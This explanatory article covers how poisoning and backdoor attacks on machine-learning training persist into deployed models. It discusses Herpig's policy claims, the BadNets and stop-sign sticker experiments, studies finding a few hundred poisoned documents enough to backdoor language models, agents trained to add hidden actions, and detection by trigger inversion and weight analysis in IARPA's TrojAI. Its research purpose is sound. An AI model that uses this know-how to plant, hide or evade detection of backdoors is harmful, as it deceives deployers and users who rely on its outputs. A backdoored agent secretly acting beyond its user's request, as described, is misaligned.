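# How attacks on the training of machine learning systems carry over into deployment

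## What it means for a deployed system to inherit a compromise

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Organisations use such systems to recognise road signs in a car's camera feed, flag odd network traffic and answer questions in ordinary language. The organisation that runs a system, the deployer, often did not train it. Anyone who tampers with the training can therefore plant a flaw in a product that others will install.

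In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, a policy analysis for the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Herpig (2019) claimed that once a model is in use, nobody in the deployment environment can change what went wrong in training. He added that the damage can spread through the IT systems, sensors and machinery around the model. Whether the first claim is right depends partly on what "change" means and partly on facts about neural networks that researchers can test.

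### From training data to a running model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values inside it. An image classifier, for instance, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability wins. The adjustable values are the weights: the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model computes. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early and much-cited study of tampered neural networks, write the training problem like this:

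$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

F is the network and Θ its weights. Each x is one of the S training examples, z is its correct label, and the loss L measures how far the network's prediction is from that label. Training searches for the weights that minimize the total loss on these examples. In practice the solution is only approximate, and the search can take weeks on many processors. The formula does not distinguish examples planted by an attacker from legitimate ones.

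The developer then measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of the training. If the accuracy is high enough, the developer hands over the weights, which usually stay fixed while the model makes predictions on new inputs. The exception is online learning, in which training continues on data collected while the system is in use.

There are several ways a deployer can come to use weights that someone else trained. It can send its training data and a description of the network to a cloud provider, and accept the weights it gets back if they reach a target accuracy on examples the provider never saw. It can download a finished model from a public repository and adapt it with further training, which here means any training that people do after the attack without suspecting it. The result is a derived model, as is any model made by compressing another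 or imitating its outputs. The deployer can also rent access to a model through a provider's interface, without ever holding the weights.

### The vocabulary of a training attack

Data poisoning means adding, changing or deleting training data in order to alter the trained model. Herpig gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who deletes every picture of a blue-eyed person from a collection of criminals' portraits. A face recognition system trained on the remaining pictures might then let blue-eyed offenders pass, so a compromise can consist of missing data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model's parameters, and notes that an attacker may also alter the source code of the learning algorithm.

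Much of the research concerns one kind of planted flaw, called a backdoor or, in some sources, a trojan. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. In a sign classifier, the trigger might be a sticker and the payload the label "speed limit". In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase and the payload a piece of text, or an action if the model operates other software.

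Gu and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. The tampered model must reach the deployer's target accuracy on ordinary inputs, because otherwise the deployer will reject it. And on every input that contains the trigger, its output must differ from the output of an honestly trained model. Two measurements correspond to these conditions:

- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.
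- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Neither number means much alone. A model that labels every picture "speed limit" has a perfect attack success rate, but no one would install it. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the backdoor will go off by accident and make users suspicious.

### Herpig's three environments

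Herpig distinguishes three settings in which an attacker can interfere: the training environment, the deployment environment and the outside world. The training environment comprises the systems, data and people that produce a model, including rented cloud services. The deployment environment comprises the systems in which the finished model runs and the networks, sensors and machinery connected to them. He separates these two environments from the outside world by the defender's legitimate control over the model's inner workings. The outside world is whatever neither the trainer nor the deployer directly controls, such as the road signs that a camera films, the firms that sell data and the platforms where strangers share trained models.

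He writes that a compromise from training "cannot be changed in the deployment environment and will be carried over". He adds that a compromised model can affect the IT systems and networks in that environment, and that compromised parts such as sensors or brakes can in turn distort what the model receives or what happens to its decisions. He considers complete failure rather unlikely because such parts normally belong to a larger set of redundant safety features, but he expects attacks on single parts to lower robustness.

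Herpig gives two reasons why a flaw in a model would last longer than a flaw in ordinary software. First, people cannot readily explain a model's outputs, so they have trouble telling a manipulated output from an ordinary mistake. Second, software vendors issue regular updates, but developers may retrain a model rarely or never. When they do retrain it, they may unknowingly reuse the poisoned data and reintroduce the flaw. Herpig adds that whoever runs the deployment environment may know nothing about the security of the original training. He ran no experiments, and much of his reasoning is about the habits of organisations, which can change without any advance in the science of neural networks.

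### Three readings of "cannot be changed"

On the trivial reading, the sentence means only that the poisoned pictures were used in training and that nothing done later can change this. The same is true of every past event, so this reading doesn't help a deployer predict what the model will do.

The practical reading says that the deployer lacks the means of repair. It may not know about the attack, or it may lack the training data, the computing power or the staff. Herpig remarks elsewhere in the report that deployed models may have no direct update channel and no option of retraining, or may depend on third parties for a fix. Read this way the claim is plausible, but it varies from deployer to deployer. It fits a sealed unit in a car much better than a company with its own data and its own engineers. It fits the customer of a rented model best of all, since that customer cannot touch the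 weights. (Herpig files rented models under the outside world, so the deployers with the least power to repair anything are not quite inside the environment his sentence is about.)

On the strong reading, nobody can repair the delivered model, where repair means changing the weights so that the planted behaviour is gone. Herpig's own report gives grounds for doubting this, since he names retraining as a response for those who discover that an attacker has compromised a model. One could fairly object that this advice is for those who guard the training environment, and that training and shipping a new model replaces the compromised one rather than repairing it. But his definition still counts against the strong reading, because a defender in the deployment environment can alter the weights if they have legitimate control over the model's inner workings. It remains unclear whether anyone can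 alter the right weights without knowing what the attacker planted.

Researchers proposed repairs of this kind soon afterwards. *NNoculation* (2020), for example, describes a defence that retrains a delivered, backdoored network on randomly perturbed validation data, without assuming anything about the trigger's shape, size or location. Such proposals do not refute the strong reading, but they make it a question that experiments can settle.

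Even if a deployer cannot remove the flaw, they can still limit the harm through containment, which means restricting what the compromised model can receive or cause while leaving its weights unchanged. Herpig mentions one such safeguard, requiring a human to approve certain decisions before they trigger anything further. In a later paper on the machine learning supply chain, Herpig recommends that decision-makers require fail-safes and resiliency measures.

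### One sticker, two attacks

A deployed model can also go wrong without inheriting a compromise from training. Suppose a car's classifier labels a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. A bystander could not tell from this whether anyone had tampered with the training, because an attack on the training and an attack on the trained model can look the same.

The first begins at deployment. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained two sign classifiers normally, with accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on their test sets. They then computed patterns of black and white stickers, shaped to resemble graffiti, to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label from many distances and angles. On a real stop sign, the stickers produced the intended error in 100% of the images from the laboratory test and in 84.8%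 of the video frames from a moving car. The attack involved no tampering with training and instead exploited a weakness the classifiers already had. NIST and most researchers call an input modified in this way an adversarial example.

In the second attack, Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a detector trained on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They used three alternative stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three tampered detectors classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the untampered detector. But in one of the three, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an attentive buyer might have noticed.

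A variant of the experiment, in which the backdoor was meant to cause any wrong label, shows how much of the error comes from the sticker and how much from the model. The average accuracy of the detector without the backdoor fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with stickers, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy slightly. The backdoored detector scored 1.3% on signs with the same kind of sticker.

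Eykholt and colleagues had to design a sticker to suit an existing model, and assumed full knowledge of it, whereas Gu and colleagues chose the sticker first and made the model respond to it. An attacker using the second method can therefore pick something inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if defences against adversarial examples such as the first sticker succeed, because neural networks normally work by recognising some property of an input and treating that input differently. The backdoor is also present in every copy of the weights, so tampering with the model once can make every car that uses it vulnerable.

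However, someone must still trigger an inherited backdoor after deployment, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data given to the model later. Other inherited flaws cause errors without any further action by an attacker. For example, a model whose training data lacked blue-eyed faces would go wrong whenever it was shown a blue-eyed person.

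Both stop-sign experiments measured a model's output, not the behaviour of a car, and the physical test by Gu and colleagues used only one photographed sign. The difference between output and behaviour matters because, as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports, commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. That study examined attacks that begin at deployment, but the memory comes after the model in the processing chain, so it should also make a backdoor harder to exploit.

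### What has to be true

Herpig's claim, on the practical reading and together with his warning about connected systems, rests on five premises.

1. The flaw is stored in what the trainer delivers. If it existed only in the trainer's files or servers, it would stay behind at handover.
2. The checks at handover miss it. A deployer who finds the flaw can refuse the model.
3. Further training leaves it in place. Many deployers adapt a model before they use it, and they might erase a backdoor without ever learning that it was there.
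4. The deployer cannot reliably remove it. "Reliably" matters here, since a repair that works on backdoors planted by researchers is of limited comfort to someone who cannot tell whether it worked on an unknown one.
5. Connected systems give it effect. A wrong label hurts nobody until something brakes, blocks or pays because of it.

A deployer who has found a backdoor's trigger has a much better chance of removing the backdoor, and one who has found nothing has little reason to try. Assumptions that hold for one system may also fail for another. A small sign classifier and a large language model, for example, differ in how people train them, check them and connect them to other things.

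A network monitor that learns what normal traffic looks like after installation has no finished training from which to inherit a compromise. Herpig treats such online learning as a separate case, in which the attacker can poison the training inside the deployment environment.

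## How an attack on training becomes part of the model

For Herpig's claim to hold, the flaw must be in what the trainer hands over, which is usually a file of weights. An attacker who fully controls the training can set some of those weights directly, while one who can only add training examples has to rely on the training procedure to change the weights.

### One set of weights, two rules

Let π be the share of poisoned examples. The quantity that training minimizes then has two parts:

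$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}(\Theta) = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x), z)\right] + \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\left[\mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x'), z')\right]$$

Θ is again the list of weights, F the network and L its error on one example. Each E is an average over one group of examples. An ordinary input x has its correct label z, and an input x′ with the trigger has the label z′ that the attacker chose. Ordinary inputs lack the trigger, so fitting one group need not conflict with fitting the other. Weights that fit both groups have a lower total loss than weights that fit only the ordinary examples, and training moves towards them.

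A classifier with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its inputs are x, which is −1 or +1, and t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. It computes a score s = a·x + b·t and converts it into a probability for the label +1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the clean examples, t is 0 and the correct label is the same as x. In the poisoned examples, x is −1 and t is 1, but the label is +1.

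Suppose training ends with a = 4 and b = 8. A clean input scores 4 or −4 and gets the right label with probability 0.98. A triggered input with x = −1 scores −4 + 8 = 4 and gets the wrong label with probability 0.98. The backdoor is the number b, which is stored in the same file as a. The model multiplies b by zero on every clean input, so a test on clean inputs gives the same result whether b is 8 or 0.

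If the deployer continues the training on clean data, each step changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Because t is 0 in all the clean data, the gradient for b is zero and b stays at 8. Clean training can still weaken the backdoor by raising a, since a triggered input with x = −1 scores 8 − a. If every step uses all the clean data and the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of the steps) is 0.1, each step raises a by 0.1/(1 + e^a), which is very little once the classifier is nearly always right. After 1,000 steps, a is about 5 and the triggered input still gets the wrong label with probability 0.95. Raising a to 8, where the triggered score is zero and both labels are equally likely, takes about 29,300 steps.

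This illustration is simplified, since real networks don't reserve one weight for the trigger. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on clean data usually changes some of the weights that a backdoor depends on. Many developers also use weight decay, which would gradually reduce b by shrinking every weight a little at each step.

### Room for a second rule

The example works because the clean data never use t. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this into a general condition in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their learner picks, from a fixed class of rules, one that makes the fewest errors on its training set. They define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate groups of inputs outside the ordinary data that the learner could label arbitrarily without changing its answers on the ordinary data. A backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least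 one for groups that an attacker can reach by adding a trigger. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

For linear rules, if inputs have d dimensions but ordinary data vary in only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. Gu and colleagues used dimensions of this kind when they put their triggers for handwritten digits in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. But there is no spare capacity when ordinary data fill the whole region of possible inputs on both sides of a straight boundary, because moving the boundary to fit the attacker's examples would mislabel ordinary ones.

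Spare capacity explains why a second rule fits, but not why training would produce a good detector for the trigger. For that, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a slightly richer model exactly. It is a single artificial neuron that adds a squared term to a linear score:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2 + c$$

Here w, β and c are weights, and u is the direction in which the squared term measures the input. On clean data alone, training sets β to zero. With poisoned examples, β grows in proportion to their share π and to the square of the trigger's strength α. On a triggered input, the squared term multiplies β by another factor of α², so the backdoor's effect on the score grows as πα⁴, compared with πα² in a purely linear model. When π is small, the effect on clean accuracy is tiny, of order π².

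Seddik and Seddik also ran simulations with the statistics of digit images. With 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. The proofs assume that u points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When the researchers let training find the direction, u reached between 60% and 95% of the ideal alignment, so the assumption favors the attacker but is not unreasonable.

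### The trigger detector inside a real network

Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image networks behave in much this way. They first considered an attack that adds a second network to detect the trigger and override the original. But a customer who outsources the training usually specifies the network's structure, and would notice an extra part. The experiments therefore tested whether the customer's own network could do both jobs with the right weights.

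Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on a standard network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the false label for at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. In a harder version, the network had to label every triggered digit as the next digit up, so it had to learn a second answer for each digit. It got this second answer wrong for only 0.56% of triggered images. Poisoned images making up 10% of the training data were enough.

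The researchers then looked at which parts of the networks responded to the trigger. In the digit network, some filters in the first layer appeared only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign detector, which mistook stop signs with stickers for speed-limit signs, had three groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when a sticker was present, but no dedicated filters in its first layer. Gu and colleagues suggest that because the stickers varied in size and angle, the network had to combine several layers to recognise them.

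In the last experiment in BadNets, a user downloads the tampered US sign detector and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the early layers, which extract shapes and colours, and retrains the final three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted model got 74.9% of clean signs right, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model adapted from a detector trained on clean data. On signs with the trigger sticker, it got 61.6% right, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The neurons that had responded to stickers on US signs also responded to them on Swedish signs.

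When the researchers amplified those neurons before handing over the model, accuracy at one setting fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract matches this amplified version, not the plain one. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can remain in layers that a user reuses, but weaker evidence about further training in general, because this user never retrained the layers that contained the detector.

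### How many poisoned examples it takes

The attacker in these experiments controlled the entire training process and sometimes had to adjust its settings to make the attack work. Most people who could tamper with a language model's data can only publish text and hope the developer collects it for pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text gathered largely from the public web. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker must supply a fixed percentage of this text. If that were right, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

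Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is a harmless payload. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

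The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern held in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues used poisoned data to make an open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

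The two-weight classifier suggests why the share of poisoned examples matters so little. Suppose training passes through the data once, in batches of fixed size. Each poisoned example that the classifier still gets wrong raises b by about the same amount, no matter how many clean examples come between one and the next. Clean examples raise a, which b has to outweigh, but more and more slowly, so doubling the clean data adds only about 0.7 to a. The attacker would therefore need only a few more poisoned examples for a much larger dataset.

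Seddik and Seddik offer their model as a mechanism for the finding, but the number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't quite constant in it. The trigger strength needed grows as π^(−1/4). If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger must be about 2.1 times as strong. In a linear model it would have to be 4.5 times as strong, so the squared term helps the attacker a great deal. The comparison with language models is loose, however, because a phrase in a text has no obvious strength to increase.

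Others have since looked for the threshold with different payloads. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a tendency to comply with unsafe requests. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent (a language model that operates other software) to add a hidden action to the ones its user requested. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also concerns agents, but with the poison in the pretraining text.

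| Study | Training stage and model size | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 succeeded |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 1 to 8 billion | Compliance with unsafe requests | Success levelled off beyond about 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Hidden action by an agent | None succeeded below 750; success was common from about 1,000 |
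| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, then further training, 4 billion | Agent behaviour | With 2,500, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts |

So the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack to succeed isn't the same in every case. Pallakonda and colleagues agree that success depends on this number rather than on the poisoned share of the data. In their 161 training runs, attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half the data. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. They also found that chance affects the outcome near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

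Souly and colleagues' 250-document result undermines the assumption that a very large training set protects a model, but it is easy to read too much into the number. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it comes from an attack that made models produce gibberish, tested on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It doesn't show that so few documents could plant a complicated policy such as stealing data, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

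### What the clean data contribute

To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs some clean data in the training set. In the two-weight classifier, every poisoned example has x = −1 and t = 1, so on poisoned data alone each step that raises b lowers a by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, a becomes negative, and the classifier gives the label +1 to x = −1 even without the trigger. Clean examples with x = −1 push a back up, so b has to produce the attacker's label when the trigger is present.

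Pallakonda and colleagues observed the same thing in their agents. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models performed the hidden action on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2%, so using too much poison can make the attack easier to notice.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that adding clean data to poisoned data can make a backdoor appear. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain first name. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the instruction, for prompts with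 other names or none. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

A small digit classifier showed a similar effect. Clarke and colleagues put a patch on 500 training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The patch also made the classifier read other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which clean images the researchers added.

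Their explanation resembles the two-weight example. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the odd behaviour to either, and it favours the task because that takes a smaller change to the model. Clean examples of the same task rule this out. In a simple regression model, the fraction of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present but the task is not is

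$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{d + q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned task. The constants c and d express how strongly training resists a change to the trigger's weight and to the task's weight. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, c = 1,500 and d = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

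This is more consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues than it first seems. Each of their fine-tuning sets for the chat model contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. The clean data they increased a hundredfold were ordinary instructions. Every set therefore already included the contrast between harmful requests with and without the trigger, and they varied the less relevant data.

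The formula does not cover every case. One of the two language models learned the German backdoor from poisoned lists alone once there were 50,000 of them, which the regression model cannot explain. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a poison, including one case where making a quarter of the data clean nearly stopped a trait from passing between models. Their own language-model experiments were limited to fine-tuning two fairly small models. Still, they show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it separately can wrongly conclude that the full mixture is safe.

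### Compromise without a trigger

In Herpig's case of the missing blue-eyed offenders, which involves no trigger, the outcome depends on which photographs remain. The two-weight classifier can represent this case with a third input, g, which is 1 for a blue-eyed face and 0 otherwise. If blue-eyed people are missing among the offenders but still present among everyone else, a weight on g that counts against "offender" lowers the loss, so the classifier treats blue eyes as a sign of innocence, as Herpig predicts. If they are missing from both groups, g is always 0 during training and its weight never changes. The classifier's answer for a blue-eyed face then depends on the other features and the weight's initial value, so the error could go in either direction.

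A cruder attack simply lowers the model's accuracy. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a model that many users train together, in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class with 99% success. They expect a test on validation data to expose such a model before anyone uses it. Herpig also mentions attackers who delete the training data or cripple the training environment with ransomware. If these attacks succeed completely, there is no model to deliver and deployment is delayed.

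Theft can matter after deployment even though it doesn't change the model's weights. In February 2019 a security researcher found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese company that supplied face recognition and crowd analysis to the police. The database held identification numbers, addresses, photographs and other records of about 2.5 million people. Herpig observes that an adversary who had found it first could have altered the data or used them in targeted attacks.

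Someone who has seen the training data may also work out where the finished model will be weak. For example, if a thief sees that the collection has too few blue-eyed faces, there is no need to delete any. A thief in the training environment could also steal details of the model itself, including the full knowledge of a classifier that Eykholt and colleagues needed for their stickers. Such knowledge helps but isn't always necessary, because inputs that fool one model sometimes fool another.

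A deployer cannot remove this kind of compromise from the weights, because the attacker added nothing to them. Training a new model would make stolen weights less useful, but if the developer uses the same photographs again, the thief will still know which faces are missing from them.

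## Why checks before deployment can miss the compromise

A deployer usually tests a model before installing it, but ordinary acceptance tests can miss a backdoor. In the two-weight classifier, a test on clean inputs gave the same result with and without the backdoor. Someone who can read the weights has better ways to look for a backdoor.

### What an accuracy test measures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. If the bank tests the classifier on 10,000 randomly drawn applications that it kept back and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the classifier gets fewer than 0.03% of such applications wrong. But the firm may have added a rule that approves any loan if the last digits of the requested amount fit a secret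 pattern, and it can then sell advice on which amounts to request. Honest applicants would almost never match the pattern by chance, so the bank's estimate would be correct for them but would not apply to people who bought the firm's advice.

Testing random strings is an impractical way to find a trigger that must be matched exactly. If the trigger is 10 characters long and drawn from an alphabet of 100, there are 100^10 = 10^20 possible strings. Trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. The tester would also have to know the trigger's length and recognise the payload when it appeared.

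In practice, backdoors in language models are often less exact than this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in several models and tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, but partial triggers worked much less often in another family of models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce the harmful answers.

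This tolerance can greatly change the odds that a random string sets off the backdoor. If any three of the ten characters in the right places were enough, about 114 in a million random strings would set it off. If five were needed, a million random strings would probably all fail to do so. Random testing can therefore catch a backdoor that responds to partial matches, but only if the tester tries strange strings as well as ordinary requests.

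### Searching with the weights in hand

A tester with the weights can do better than guessing by calculating how a small change to the input would affect the output. In the two-weight classifier, the score rises by b = 8 for each unit of t, so this calculation reveals the trigger. In the ten-character example, if each correct character moved the output slightly towards the payload, the tester could find the trigger one character at a time, in at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 tries.

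Trigger inversion applies this idea to real networks. It searches backwards from an output to an input pattern that forces it. For an image classifier, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Choose a label that an attacker might want, and collect images that belong to other classes.
2. Put the same small patch on all of them and measure how far the model's outputs are from the chosen label.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the patch so that the outputs move towards that label, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
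4. Repeat until the patch stops improving, then do the same for every other label.
5. Flag the model if one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

For a target label y_t, the search looks for a change g to the input that solves

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(g(x)), y_t\right)\right] + \lambda\,\rho\left(g(x), x\right)$$

F and L are the network and its loss, as before. The function ρ measures how much g alters the input, and λ sets the penalty for large alterations. The weights Θ stay fixed while the input changes, the reverse of training. The resulting alteration need not match the attacker's trigger, as long as it produces the same behaviour.

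The other main method, weight analysis, examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. The investigator collects models of the same kind, some clean and some with known backdoors, and summarises the weights of each in a list of numbers. These may include the largest and smallest weights, their mean and spread, and the singular values of each layer, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The investigator then trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using these numbers, and applies it to the suspect. In a variant, the classifier works on individual weights, often after the investigator has subtracted the weights of a clean reference model.

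### The TrojAI tests

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop such detectors and, later, ways to remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the detectors were tested. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They gave the research teams some of the models for developing detectors and kept the rest on NIST's computers, so that nobody could tune a detector by looking at the models it would be tested on. The teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them offline on the hidden models.

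The main score was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reese and colleagues report these AUCs for two forms of weight analysis, and for the best competing detector where they compare one with the linear classifier:

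| Type of model | Summary statistics of weights | Linear classifier on weights | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Agents in simulated worlds, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in simulated worlds, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
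| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, so backdoors made by poisoning often leave marks that a program can find. But the linear classifier scored 0.96 on one set of object detectors and did little better than guessing on the next. In the third malware round, the other method's confident mistakes gave it a cross-entropy (a penalty that grows steeply for confident errors) of 0.97, whereas answering "50%" for every model would have scored 0.69.

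A weight-analysis detector is trained to recognize backdoors in one population of models, and other populations can differ in ways unrelated to backdoors, such as how training began. If two networks start from different random weights, similar neurons can end up in different positions, so comparing their weights one by one reveals little. On a separate collection of models trained from random weights, the linear classifier scored 0.54 for digit classifiers and 0.44 for traffic-sign classifiers. Sorting the weights by value first raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.90. But on models adapted from pre-trained ones, sorting discarded useful information, and the score for one network design fell from 1.00 to 0.80. A deployer who doesn't know how a model was made may therefore make the wrong choice about whether to sort.

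Changing the trigger seems to matter less, at least in small networks. In a controlled test on models that classified pictures of clothing, detectors trained on one trigger scored up to 0.99 on models with a different one.

Detection by weight statistics also got worse as models grew when one of the research teams kept the dataset and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, which fits Manoj and Blum's result that backdoors need spare capacity. But Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

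They consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for larger models, though it needs much more computation. Candidate triggers improved another team's detector on some models. Using only summaries of the weights, the detector scored 0.68 on image classifiers and 0.67 on the first malware detectors. When it instead used the gradients of the weights on inputs carrying candidate triggers, the scores rose to 0.90 and 0.91. But this second version scored 0.51 on the difficult 2023 object detectors, and the team thought the candidate triggers might have failed to activate anything.

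Inversion also has to be adapted to each kind of input. Words can't be adjusted in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. For a language model, the search may have to cover more than 32,000 tokens, and the payload can be any text, so there is no short list of labels to try. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's large language models, where even an abstract idea can be a trigger.

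### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Trigger inversion sometimes finds working triggers in models that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans and trace them to shortcuts in the training data. For example, a model whose training images show cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow.

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, searched 54 pre-trained models from trusted sources and found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard image classifier from the official PyTorch website give 93.82% of 50,000 test images the wrong label the researchers wanted. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a clean model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding one unrelated everyday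 word changed the verdict on 90% of the test reviews.

These natural triggers differ from ordinary adversarial examples because a single pattern works on most inputs, as it does with a planted backdoor. They can also mislead the last step of trigger inversion, which treats an unusually small patch as a sign of tampering. Tao and colleagues found that existing scanners were less effective against natural weaknesses than against planted ones.

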